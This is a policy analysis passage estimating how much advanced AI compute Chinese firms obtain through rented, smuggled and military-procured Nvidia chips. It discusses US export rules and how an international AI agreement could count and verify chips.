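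The Senate text would cover only customers who rent basic computing infrastructure and install their own software. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from a US think tank, points out that the same customer could instead train the same model on a managed service, where the provider also supplies the training software. The House text seems broad enough to cover finished software, which could include access to American AI models. A weaker proposal from June 2026, the Cloud Security Act, would let cloud providers report suspected misuse voluntarily, according to IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026).

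### The November 2026 rule

The Commerce Department acted before Congress finished, bringing in a rule on 19 November 2026 that BIS (2026) said would stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around controls on physical chips. The rule restricts the supply of chips to data centres that serve Chinese customers (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026), but it doesn't redefine renting as exporting.

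A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere abroad if it knows that the site will provide "significant" compute to Chinese companies. A company counts as Chinese if it, or its ultimate parent, has its headquarters in China, so a Singaporean subsidiary of ByteDance is included. (The rule treats several other countries under US arms embargoes in the same way.) "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's peak speed by the number of bits in each operation. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) equates 790 million of these units with about 50,000 H100s, so:

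790 million ÷ 50,000 = 15,800 units per H100

12 million ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s, or about 300 B200s

This limit is low enough to cover almost any AI data centre, as Garcia Herrero (2026) observes in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*. It applies to the total that a site provides to all such customers, and data centres that share work over a network count as one site. A developer could still stay below it by renting 750 H100s at each of 27 unconnected sites, as long as no other Chinese customer used those sites. That would give it about 20,000 H100s, but they would be too scattered for a single pretraining run.

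Suppliers also need licences to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the customers are, unless the buyer has an American parent. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reports that the commerce secretary considers the risk of diversion higher than normal in those five countries.

Data centres that were already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". That threat matters most to operators that need more Nvidia chips. An operator with a full building and a long contract could keep its Chinese tenant anyway. The rule has an exception for commercial recommendation systems, which might matter a lot to ByteDance. Morrison Foerster considers the rule's claims about the legality of past deals contestable.

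Chips in American data centres seem to remain largely outside the rule, because selling a chip to a US company for use in the United States isn't an export. Before the rule came out, Noah Tan warned that restricting only foreign data centres would encourage Chinese companies to rent compute in the United States instead. They have probably avoided renting there because US intelligence agencies can collect data more easily in the United States.

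Lenders and customers reacted to the rule within days. According to Faisal's account of Bloomberg's reporting, *US Chip Curbs Freeze Billions in Asian Data Centre Loans* (2026), banks and funds delayed four loans worth $7.8 billion for data centres serving ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, but nobody reported a cancelled deal. AsiaOne's *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026) reported that by early December the three companies were moving part of their 2027 budgets for Nvidia chips and computing services to Chinese alternatives. The estimates of rented compute all predate the rule, so they could soon be too high.

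### How much China rents

ChinaTalk's estimate of 1.03 million H100e (range 0.6 to 1.8 million) came from a Monte Carlo simulation. Zakaria gave each known project a range of possible sizes, and the simulation repeatedly picked a value from each range and added the values up. Projects with a confirmed number of chips, such as INF Tech's, got a narrow range. The ByteDance-Oracle cluster in Johor was the biggest variable. Zakaria relied on tenders and press reports for American, European and other Asian data centres. A final multiplier allowed for undiscovered rentals.

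The three deals with known chip counts make up only about 13 per cent of the central estimate. Most of the rest depends on the Oracle cluster, less well-documented projects and the multiplier. ChinaTalk asked the four largest American cloud companies what share of their compute served Chinese firms, and none would say. ChinaTalk considers smaller providers, often called neoclouds, the least understood part of the market.

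A second pair of figures, 670,000 and 9 million H100e, comes from King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, published on the newsletter The Substrate on 22 May. The lower figure is what press reports and company statements suggest Chinese companies rent. For the upper figure, King started with the world's chips and removed those that Chinese companies couldn't be renting:

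| Step | H100e remaining |
|---|---|
| Chips that Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon supplied from 2022 to 2025 | 20 million |
| Remove sales to China and to companies that don't run clouds | 16 million |
| Remove compute set aside for leading US labs | 11 million |
| Remove other chips that are not for rent | 9 million |

The 9 million therefore measures how much compute might be available to rent. Chinese companies could use all of it only if no customers elsewhere were renting any of those chips. It is also 16 times the 558,000 H100e that Corvino calculated was enough for all of China's observed AI work. Epoch AI points out that cloud companies rent out only part of what they own, so some of the 9 million isn't for rent. King calls the upper figure outsized and thinks the true one is likely to be around 670,000 if the reports are accurate.

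That makes King's lower figure the useful one, and it fits ChinaTalk's range. The two estimates aren't fully independent, because both draw on reports about the same projects in South-East Asia. ChinaTalk's central estimate is about 1.5 times King's, and a modest allowance for undiscovered rentals could explain the gap. King's figure isn't a strict minimum, because some of the reported projects may not have been running in May.

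IAPS says that 670,000 H100e would increase China's access to advanced compute by about 60 per cent, which implies a starting total of only about 1.1 million. Against the official total of 2.6 million for September 2026, the increase would be 26 per cent.

### DayOne's campus in Johor

The largest known site that might belong in these estimates is Nusajaya, a campus in Johor run by the data centre company DayOne. Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya* (2026) puts it at 584,000 H100e, seven times the size of Huawei's Horinger campus in August, and lists the owner of the chips as unknown. The campus grew in three steps:

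| Date | Buildings running | IT power | H100e | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 1 and 2 | 50 MW | 34,000 | DayOne's website |
| January 2026 | 1 to 6 | 240 MW | 282,000 | Buildings looked complete; DayOne's total for Johor |
| October 2026 | 1 to 10 | 473 MW | 584,000 | Forecast from the state of construction in April |

More than half of the current figure depends on the last row. In April, buildings 7 to 10 looked mostly finished, and Epoch AI allowed three months to complete them and three more to fill them. A chip shortage could have delayed that. Epoch AI also had to infer which chips the campus uses. It thinks they are H100s and B300s, a later Blackwell model. If every building had the density of the first two, the whole campus would have about 322,000 H100e.

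The evidence about who uses the campus is indirect. Chinese firms dominate the market for rented AI compute in South-East Asia, according to Garcia Herrero, so they quite likely use some of Nusajaya. But American cloud companies are investing more than $21 billion in AI infrastructure in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, and they have customers all over the world. Satellite images can't show whose jobs the campus runs, because the cooling equipment looks the same whoever sends them.

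Depending on how much of the campus Chinese companies use, it could account for anywhere from none to about 16 per cent of the roughly 3.6 million H100e available to them. Adding its 584,000 H100e to ChinaTalk's 1.03 million could also count ByteDance's Oracle cluster twice, because that cluster is also in Johor and may occupy some of DayOne's buildings.

To identify the users, an investigator would need leases, the chip owner's customer contracts, or statements from the companies. The new US rule might produce some of this evidence. If the campus provides more than the equivalent of 760 H100s to Chinese companies, its operator should apply for a licence by February. US officials would then learn who the customers are, even if the public didn't.

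### Can companies train models from a distance?

Latency, the delay in sending signals over long distances, doesn't seem to prevent Chinese companies from using their foreign chips for large-scale training. A ChinaTalk article suggests that it probably does, but a reader disputes this in a comment under the article. If all the chips for a pretraining run are in one building in Johor, the messages between them never go to China. The developer mainly has to send the training data before the run and fetch the finished model afterwards.

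Even the data for a very large run is manageable. Suppose a developer wants to send 35 trillion tokens, the amount in Tech Buzz China's estimates for Kimi K3, and stores each as a four-byte number. Over a link that carries 10 gigabits, or 1.25 gigabytes, per second:

35 trillion × 4 bytes = 140,000 gigabytes

140,000 ÷ 1.25 = 112,000 seconds, or about 31 hours

Distance would be a serious problem for a developer splitting one pretraining run between Johor and Shanghai. They are about 3,800 kilometres apart, and light in a fibre travels 200,000 kilometres a second, so a message and its reply would take at least 38 milliseconds. Chips in the same hall can exchange messages thousands of times faster.

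The companies' behaviour also suggests that training abroad works. Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in South-East Asia, according to Noah Tan.

China's restrictions on data exports may be a bigger obstacle than distance, as the reader who disputed the latency argument thought. They cover personal data and data that China considers important to national security. They shouldn't prevent a company from pretraining abroad on public web pages, but they could make it harder to train on Chinese users' conversations or to serve those users from Malaysia. A company with many customers outside China, such as ByteDance, could use its foreign chips for them and keep domestic work in China.

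The chips that Chinese developers rent outside China include some of the best hardware they can use, and much of that hardware may be in clusters large enough for pretraining. An agreement on AI therefore shouldn't treat rented chips as second-rate.

### Which state would declare the chips?

An agreement could assign a rented chip to the state where it is, the state of the company that owns it, or the state of the company that uses it. Suppose an American cloud company owns 100,000 H100e in Johor, and a Chinese developer rents them all. The states' declarations would look like this:

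| What the states list | Malaysia | United States | China | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips on their territory | 100,000 | 0 | 0 | 100,000 |
| Chips their companies own | 0 | 100,000 | 0 | 100,000 |
| Chips their companies use | 0 | 0 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Whatever gives each the most | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 300,000 |
| Whatever gives each the least | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, Malaysia lists only chips that Malaysian companies use, the United States lists only chips on American soil, and China lists only chips that Chinese companies own. Each declaration is accurate by its own definition, but none of them includes the 100,000 H100e.

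A common rule would make the countries' counts add up correctly, but each of the three possible rules has a weakness. Under a rule based on territory, Malaysia would count the chips. It is in the best position to do so, since it controls access to the building and can let inspectors read serial numbers. But if Malaysia didn't join the agreement, the count would omit the whole cluster. A developer could also avoid being counted by renting in another country that hadn't joined. Even a complete Malaysian list wouldn't add the chips to China's total, so China could meet a national limit while its companies trained models in Johor.

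The owner's state has better access to information about customers. Heim and Egan point out in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service* that cloud companies can measure and control how much compute each customer uses as part of normal billing. But under an ownership rule, compute that Chinese customers rent from American companies would count toward the American limit, which would give those companies a reason to turn Chinese customers away or to put their chips in subsidiaries elsewhere. At the YTL site in Johor, investigators would first have to find out whether Speedmatrix owned the chips it ran for Alibaba.

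Listing chips by user would assign them to the country whose developers benefit, as a limit on national AI development requires. China could require companies headquartered there to report their foreign contracts. But it could not independently check the hardware, and neither could foreign inspectors without the host country's consent. Resale could also cause double counting within China's list. If Alibaba rented 10,000 chips in Johor and sublet them to Moonshot, both companies might report them, so the rule would have to count chips only under the company that runs work on them.

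"User" also needs a definition that companies can't evade through a foreign subsidiary. The November rule has one, based on where the ultimate parent has its headquarters, although a company could respond by moving its headquarters. The nuclear formula of territory, jurisdiction or control is less helpful. ByteDance controls what a rented chip calculates, but the cloud company can switch the chip off and the host government can seize it, so China, the cloud company's home state and the host state could each plausibly claim or deny control.

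The most reliable solution would combine the records and count each chip once. The host would list every chip by serial number, the owner's state would report which customer had it and for how long, and the user's state would report its companies' contracts. Only the user's state would count the compute towards its limit. If chips moved between customers during the year, the states could divide the compute by time, so that a company using 20,000 H100e for six months would account for 10,000 H100e-years.

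This could work for ByteDance's Oracle cluster even if Malaysia stayed out of the agreement, because the United States would have Oracle's billing records to compare with ByteDance's contracts. Malaysia might also be willing to help, since its government told data centres in November to comply with the US rules, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). But if a Chinese company rented from a local provider in a country outside the agreement, neither the host nor the owner's state would have to report anything. China's declaration would be the only official record, and even that might not exist if the company hid the contract.

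## Smuggled chips

Chips smuggled into China would belong on a Chinese declaration whether the agreement assigned chips by territory, owner or user. The people who hold them have strong reasons not to declare them, and the secrecy around these chips also makes them hard to count. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), the most detailed attempt to count them, estimates the total at 660,000 H100e by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

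### From allegations to an estimate

Epoch AI started with indictments and press investigations from 2024 and 2025 that describe chips leaving the legal supply chain. It excluded attempts that are known to have failed. The remaining cases involve about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e:

| Alleged case | H100e | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Supermicro servers | 141,000 | 50% |
| Megaspeed | 111,000 | 39% |
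| Ten smaller cases | 30,000 | 11% |

Some of these chips may never have reached China. Epoch AI assumes that between half and all of the Supermicro servers did, and between none and all of the missing Megaspeed chips. It then takes off about a fifth for inaccurate reporting. With the middle of each range:

0.75 × 141,000 + 0.5 × 111,000 + 30,000 ≈ 191,000

191,000 × 0.8 ≈ 153,000 H100e

The last step divides by the unknown share of smuggling that journalists and investigators have detected. Epoch AI's median estimate is 25 per cent, influenced by estimates that about 25 per cent of tax evasion and 33 per cent of corporate fraud are detected. It expects a higher detection rate than for some other illegal trades because catching a repeat offender also reveals earlier shipments. Its 90 per cent range is 10 to 80 per cent in the main text but 10 to 60 per cent in a footnote.

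| Detection rate | Total from all 282,000 alleged H100e | Total from the reduced 153,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.8 million | 1.5 million |
| 25% | 1.1 million | 610,000 |
| 80% | 350,000 | 190,000 |

The right-hand column is close to the result of Epoch AI's full simulation of these cases, which has a median of 530,000 H100e and a range of 180,000 to 1.6 million. Most of the uncertainty therefore comes from the detection rate, and more research on the known cases wouldn't reduce it much. Epoch AI considers it almost certain that the true total is above 300,000. The diversion cases alone don't support that much confidence, since the simulation's median and range imply roughly a one-in-five chance that the total is below 300,000.

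Epoch AI's second estimate starts from the black market inside China. For 2024 it assumes 38 to 150 dealers, each selling between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. The midpoints, in terms of ratios, are about 75 dealers and 1,565 chips. Some users import chips without a dealer, so Epoch AI assumes that dealers handle 82 per cent of the trade:

75 × 1,565 ÷ 0.82 ≈ 143,000 chips in 2024

For 2025 it widened the range for the number of dealers and allowed for much larger sales between April and July, when the US ban on the H20 was in force and one dealer reportedly sold about $400 million of chips. The median for both years together is 700,000 H100e, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

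Since a smuggled chip must leave the legal supply chain and reach a buyer in China, the two methods should give roughly the same total. Epoch AI combined them by repeatedly drawing a value from each simulation and averaging the two, with more weight on the diversion cases. Averaging narrows the range because two extreme values rarely come up together. But the narrower range is fully justified only if the errors in the two estimates are unrelated, and five of the smaller cases are used in both. Some of the chips dealers were selling may also have come from the Supermicro servers.

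### Three estimates that share their evidence

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, had already estimated smuggling in 2024. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) gives a median of about 140,000 chips and a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. ChinaTalk added its own estimate for 2025 to reach 452,000 H100e. In H100e, the three compare like this:

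| Estimate | 2024 | 2025 | Both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS, as Epoch AI converts it | 103,000 | n/a | n/a |
| ChinaTalk | 140,000 | 312,000 | 452,000 |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 | 480,000 | 663,000 |

ChinaTalk counted each of CNAS's 140,000 chips as one H100e. In CNAS's model, about a third of them were A100s, which are much slower than H100s. Epoch AI's conversion would lower ChinaTalk's total to about 415,000. Epoch AI has a higher figure for 2025, partly because it assumes that about half of that year's smuggled chips were Blackwells.

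The three estimates are broadly compatible, but they don't confirm one another. ChinaTalk took its 2024 figure from CNAS and used a similar simulation for 2025. Epoch AI took its 2024 ranges for dealers and sales from CNAS, so the calculation above was likely to come out near CNAS's 140,000. All three also rely on many of the same newspaper investigations. If dealers exaggerated their sales to reporters, all three estimates would be too high.

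A single case can also affect more than one estimate. News of the Supermicro charges raised ChinaTalk's median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000, and the same case accounts for half of Epoch AI's alleged total. Both estimates relied on reports of a surge in 2025. Wu and Olcott (2025) found in *Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled to China after Trump export controls* that at least $1 billion of Nvidia chips reached China in three months of that year.

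In a partly separate check, CNAS researchers found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024. CNAS calls these data patchy and likely unreliable. For example, several sellers could have listed the same chips.

Grunewald, one of the two people behind the CNAS model, wrote in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (November 2026) that smuggled and remotely accessed chips probably make up almost half of China's AI compute. The share is 52 per cent by ChinaTalk's numbers.

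### Trade records

Customs data provide evidence that doesn't depend on dealers or prosecutors. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports, according to Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*. The Supermicro allegations give a price for converting the gap into chips:

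$2.5 billion ÷ 141,000 H100e ≈ $17,700 per H100e

$3.2 billion ÷ $17,700 ≈ 180,000 H100e

That figure, from one route, would be more than a quarter of Epoch AI's median. If importers declared black-market prices, which can be up to twice the maker's price, the figure would be about 90,000.

The gap could also have innocent causes. Malaysia may list Hong Kong or Singapore as the destination of a server that passes through there on its way to China, while China still lists Malaysia as the origin. Some of the servers may contain no restricted chips. The records are consistent with large-scale smuggling but can't prove it.

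C4ADS (2026), a report by a US non-profit that investigates illicit networks, identified 50 shipments from 2023 to 2025 that carried restricted Nvidia chips through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China. The shipments were worth about $13.4 million in total. At the same price, that is roughly 760 H100e, or about 0.1 per cent of Epoch AI's median. The records are good evidence that these routes exist, but C4ADS counted only chips named in the available documents, so the total is a poor guide to how much passes along them.

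The April estimates don't include newer cases. In October 2026, Malaysia intercepted servers worth $12.2 million, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026). The following month, Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reported charges against a Chinese national over 917 smuggled servers. At the usual eight chips per server, that would be about 7,300 chips.

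Some smuggled chips may also leave China. WireScreen's *The Malaysia–Hong Kong–Russia Chip Pipeline* identifies Chinese companies that claim to resell restricted Nvidia chips to Russia through warehouses in Hong Kong.

### The Supermicro case

Supermicro is an American company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. In March 2026 US prosecutors announced the arrest of its co-founder, Yih-Shyan Liaw. They accuse him of masterminding a $2.5 billion scheme to send servers to China through a company in South-East Asia. Liaw has pleaded not guilty (Gerut, 2026, *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled*). Supermicro was not a defendant in the case, and an internal investigation was under way in May.

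In October a broker, Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracy to evade export controls and to smuggle goods, according to ServerNews' *Подрядчик Supermicro Тин-Вэй Сунь признался в контрабанде серверов с ИИ-чипами NVIDIA* (2026). Sun's sentencing is expected in September 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*. Taiwanese prosecutors have also charged nine people, including one Nvidia employee and two from Supermicro, with illegally exporting AI servers to China (ABC News, *Taiwan charges 9 over AI server exports to China*, 2026).

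Sun's plea is strong evidence that the scheme existed, but the number of chips is less certain. The indictment explicitly describes only $510 million of servers reaching China, in April and May 2025. At $17,700 per H100e, that is about 29,000 H100e, a fifth of the amount in Epoch AI's list. The higher figure relies on the indictment's broader statement that most of the servers the South-East Asian company ordered on the defendants' instructions went to China.

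### The Megaspeed case

The evidence against Megaspeed, the cloud company in Singapore, is weaker. The company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025, but Nvidia found servers equivalent to only about 86,000 chips at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI lists the missing 50,000 chips, most of them Blackwells, as 111,000 H100e. The chips could be in China, in storage or at sites that Nvidia didn't visit.

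The US Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024. According to a joint statement by the Departments of Commerce and Justice (2026), Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, the same month US and Singaporean officials inspected the company, and the Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. As of 11 November 2026, no charges against Megaspeed or Nvidia had been reported, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026).

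On 23 November the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six other companies on its Entity List, a trade blacklist. They now need a licence for anything US export rules cover, and officials will normally refuse it. The department cited a "significant risk" of diversion, but as Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out, it didn't say in its rule that any diversion had occurred. The other six include Speedmatrix, the Megaspeed subsidiary that ran chips for Alibaba in Johor.

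Singapore is still investigating whether Megaspeed broke the country's laws. It questioned the company's former chief executive but found no basis for prosecution, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026). Megaspeed says it obeys export controls and cooperated with the inspections. It has hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its chips, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026).

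That census could change the estimate of smuggling a lot. If it found all 50,000 chips outside China, detected smuggling in the simple calculation above would fall by 0.5 × 111,000 × 0.8 ≈ 44,000 H100e. At a detection rate of 25 per cent, the estimated total would fall by about 178,000 H100e.

### Who gets the chips and how well they work

One broker arranged a $120 million sale of 2,400 H100s to a Chinese maker of electrical appliances. Universities have bought small numbers of smuggled chips, and DeepSeek allegedly has several thousand Blackwells. *Supermicro smuggling probes reportedly push Nvidia to tighten AI server checks further* (Chen, 2026) says demand from companies such as Alibaba and Tencent is driving the trade, but that doesn't establish that either has bought smuggled chips.

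Many orders are small. One dealer told the *New York Times* in 2024 that companies bought 200 or 300 chips at a time. That many chips can serve models or adapt existing ones, but it is too few for frontier pretraining. The appliance maker's 2,400 H100s could repeat DeepSeek V3's training in about 48 days if they were in one cluster. Pretraining a model like Kimi K3 in six weeks would take 8,000 B200s, which is only 3 per cent of Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled compute.

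Nvidia says it does not service or support diverted systems and calls diversion "a recipe for failure". The company has an interest in discouraging the trade, but lack of support could be a real problem in a large cluster, where one faulty chip can stop a training run. According to ChinaTalk, it is unclear how easily other engineers can repair Nvidia hardware.

A rough calculation suggests that repairs are an added cost rather than a barrier. The operators of Shenzhen's Huawei cluster reported a daily failure rate of 0.03 per cent. If smuggled Nvidia chips failed at that rate and nobody could repair any of them, a cluster would lose about 10 per cent of its chips in a year:

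1 − (1 − 0.0003)³⁶⁵ ≈ 0.10

A developer using smuggled chips could buy spares to replace any that fail. Nvidia's main software is also free to download. Nvidia's newest systems, which join 72 chips in a liquid-cooled rack, are probably harder to run without the company's help than ordinary eight-chip servers.

### Why holders would leave them off a list

Selling export-controlled chips isn't illegal in China, according to Epoch AI, and dealers advertise them fairly openly. If the trade gap does reflect smuggling, importers reported many of the smuggled servers to Chinese customs, so the Chinese government could probably trace much of the smuggled stock.

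The main risk to holders of smuggled chips is US law, which forbids anyone to buy, use or service a controlled item knowing that it was exported illegally. US courts can't easily reach a company in China, but the Commerce Department can blacklist it, and its executives could risk arrest when they travel. Suppliers outside China are more exposed. The current US administration has charged 17 people in six smuggling investigations. Penalties can exceed the value of the goods. Applied Materials, an American maker of chipmaking equipment, received a $252 million penalty for illegally shipping $126 million of equipment to China.

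A chip-by-chip declaration would make these cases easier to build. If inspectors checked its serial numbers against Nvidia's sales records, they would also identify the first buyer, who may be the smuggler or a front company. Suppliers would therefore press their customers to leave the chips off the declaration. CNAS has proposed rewards for whistleblowers, modelled on a US financial regulator's scheme that pays 10 to 30 per cent of the penalty. For a $252 million penalty, the reward would be $25 million to $76 million, which could tempt people with access to the declaration to come forward.

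Some holders also have reasons to hide the chips from their own government. If a data centre received state support on condition that it used Chinese chips, declaring smuggled ones would mean admitting that it had broken that condition. Beijing might prefer not to know about the chips, particularly under an agreement that capped China's compute, because undeclared chips would give Chinese developers capacity above the limit.

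China could avoid some of these problems by including smuggled chips only in a national total, as it may already do. But inspectors couldn't check such a total against individual machines.

### Amnesty and source-blind declarations

Under an amnesty, the United States would promise not to punish companies for smuggled chips they declared by a deadline. The US tax authority ran similar programmes for hidden foreign bank accounts from 2009 to 2018. Taxpayers who came forward paid what they owed, plus penalties, but generally avoided prosecution.

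An amnesty for smuggled chips would have to cover only those that reached China before a cut-off date earlier than its announcement, or companies would rush to smuggle in more while it was open. Holders would have to prove that their chips were in China by then, for instance with customs or electricity records. Congress might object to rewarding buyers for breaking US law. If the amnesty excluded suppliers, they would still want their customers to stay silent, but including suppliers could mean dropping cases like the one against Liaw.

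A source-blind declaration would list each chip's model, location and current owner, but not how the owner got it. This would protect suppliers without pardoning them. In place of the serial number, the declaration would give a code that China calculated from the number using a secret key. If the key were not secret, Nvidia could calculate the codes for every chip it had sold and look for matches. At a site, a device that both sides trusted would read the chip's number, calculate its code and show the inspectors only whether that code was on the list. A chip that appeared at two sites would produce the same code twice. The device would have to read the number stored electronically in the chip, because smugglers sometimes remove the labels.

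However, inspectors could then no longer compare China's list directly with Nvidia's sales, which is one of the best ways to find undeclared chips. A neutral body could partly replace that check by comparing Nvidia's records with declarations from all countries and publishing only the number of missing chips. If 300,000 were missing worldwide, for instance, and China had declared 50,000 restricted chips from unknown sources, inspectors would have good reason to ask about the rest. CNAS also proposes software that lets owners outside China prove where their chips are, which would make the number of missing chips more informative.

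Hiding the source of the chips wouldn't protect most buyers. The United States has never allowed Blackwell sales to China, so a company that listed 8,000 B200s would incriminate itself even if it didn't have to say where they came from. H200s are less revealing, because a buyer could have had a US licence for them. So an agreement would probably need an amnesty for holders, as well as lists that omit sources to protect suppliers. Companies would also have to believe that a later US administration would honour the amnesty.

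Some holders would still not declare their chips, because hiding them carries little risk unless inspectors are likely to find them. The agreement could encourage these holders to come forward by making declared chips legal to repair. Nvidia could then supply parts and support that undeclared clusters couldn't get.

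## Military and defence-university compute

Restricted Nvidia chips have reached universities that do research for the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, but nobody seems to have published an estimate of the PLA's total AI compute. McFaul and Bresnick, in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, write that the thousands of PLA documents they analysed don't show even the scale of its use of American chips. The closest figure is 45,000 H100e, Corvino's guess for surveillance, military and industrial uses combined in ChinaTalk's count of AI work.

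### What a procurement notice records

Most of the public evidence comes from procurement notices, in which a military unit describes what it wants and invites companies to bid. The unit may get no acceptable offer. According to The New York Times' *Chinese Military Sought Nvidia Chips for Years, Report Says* (2026), an award record shows that the supplier agreed to deliver the chips, not that they arrived. The Jiangnan Institute of Computing Technology, a research institute of the PLA's Cyberspace Force, failed to complete some purchases of American hardware and had to list them again in another form. A count of notices would include both attempts, although at most one produced chips.

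Many records are also vague about quantities. In June 2026 the National Supercomputing Center in Jinan, which is on a US trade blacklist, awarded a contract worth 148,500 yuan ($22,000) for Nvidia RTX 5090 graphics cards and small DGX Spark desktop computers. The notice lists the quantity only as "one batch", according to Radio Free Asia's *US-sanctioned Jinan Supercomputing Center still gets Nvidia AI products* (2026). The notice doesn't specify whether the cards are the standard model, which needs a US licence, or the version Nvidia makes for China.

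The PLA's published procurement notices don't include classified purchases. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), in *China's Military AI Wish List*, add that the PLA published the notices partly to attract companies that had never worked for it. Its established suppliers may get their orders in other ways. The notices are no longer online, so other researchers can't easily recheck them.

### Searches of the public record

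Costello (2026), in *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls*, analysed more than 3,800 Chinese military and government procurement records from 2019 to 2025 for the data company WireScreen. More than 540 of them name specific AI chips. Nvidia's A100 appears in 177 records, the A800 in 70, the H100 in 58 and the H800 in 17, according to WireScreen's *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The records don't show whether controlled chips reached the military (The Wire China, *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls*), so "Acquiring" in WireScreen's title is a little too strong.

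The 540 figure also counts records rather than chips, so a small order counts as much as a large one. One Cyberspace Force unit wanted four servers with A100s that could run hashcat, a password-cracking program, while the National University of Defense Technology (NUDT) awarded a contract worth 396 million yuan (about $55 million) for a cluster of 474 nodes, or servers. The search may also have missed some orders, because military buyers often asked for Nvidia chips inside servers from approved Chinese brands, which makes the purchase look domestic.

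The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, started from a broader set of documents. Probasco and colleagues used keywords and a language model to find more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024, then read a large subset themselves. They counted robots, virtual reality and data systems as AI-related, so few of the requests are orders for chips. Most of the requests have small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests that units were experimenting.

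In later work at CSET, McFaul and Bresnick found hundreds of requests for American-designed AI hardware between 2023 and 2026. In May 2025, a PLA laboratory asked for sixteen H100s for research on electromagnetic and infrared modelling. It planned to use a DeepSeek model with 70 billion parameters and a smaller model from Alibaba. At 16-bit precision, the DeepSeek model takes up 140 gigabytes, and an H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so two chips can hold one copy. Sixteen chips could run eight copies at once, which is plenty for one laboratory, but they are far too few to train such a model from scratch.

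The military's central logistics department had earlier announced two planned purchases of about the same size, one in July 2024 for four H100s and one in January 2025 for a server with eight more, according to *China's Procurement of Restricted NVIDIA AI Chips* (Burgiss, 2025). In the January notice, the department demanded "genuine licensed products", although a military buyer had almost no chance of getting a US licence for H100s.

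C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* examined purchases by universities and research institutes, not the armed forces. It found that they bought at least 56 restricted chips for 11.9 million yuan ($1.7 million), or about 213,000 yuan each, in contracts from July 2025 to mid-January 2026. Not all of this is military compute. Four A100s went to CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, for a communications management platform, and several of the other institutions have only indirect links to the defence industry.

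### Purchases by defence universities

The seven Chinese universities with especially close ties to the defence industry are known as the "Seven Sons of National Defence". Records show that three of them bought restricted chips. Harbin Institute of Technology, which works on missiles and satellites, bought a Supermicro system with eight A100s in July 2025, and Beihang University bought a workstation with four A100s in March 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese universities performing military research acquired Super Micro servers*. It is unclear how either university got the chips.

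Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an, which researches military aircraft and missiles, has been on the US blacklist since 2001. It bought two H200s for 874,700 yuan in October 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Military-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* (2026), a Reuters story. It also rented sixteen H200s, at least 32 A100s and eight A800s through five contracts with Chinese companies in 2026.

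The prices help to explain why. One contract provided eight H200s for seven months for 441,700 yuan:

441,700 yuan ÷ (8 chips × 7 months × 730 hours) ≈ 10.8 yuan per chip-hour

At that rate, renting one H200 continuously for four and a half years would cost about as much as buying one. Renting also means the university doesn't have to find a smuggler or run and repair the server.

### How these orders compare with a frontier cluster

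A cluster of 20,000 H100e could repeat the final training run of DeepSeek's V3 in six days. The military and university orders are much smaller:

| Buyer | Chips | H100e | Time to repeat V3's run |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLA laboratory (request) | 16 H100s | 16 | 20 years |
| Harbin Institute of Technology | 8 A100s | 2.5 | 126 years |
| Beihang University | 4 A100s | 1.3 | About 250 years |
| Northwestern Polytechnical (rentals) | 16 H200s, 40 A100s and A800s | 29 | 11 years |
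| NUDT (contract) | 474 nodes | 600 to 1,900 | 2 to 6 months |

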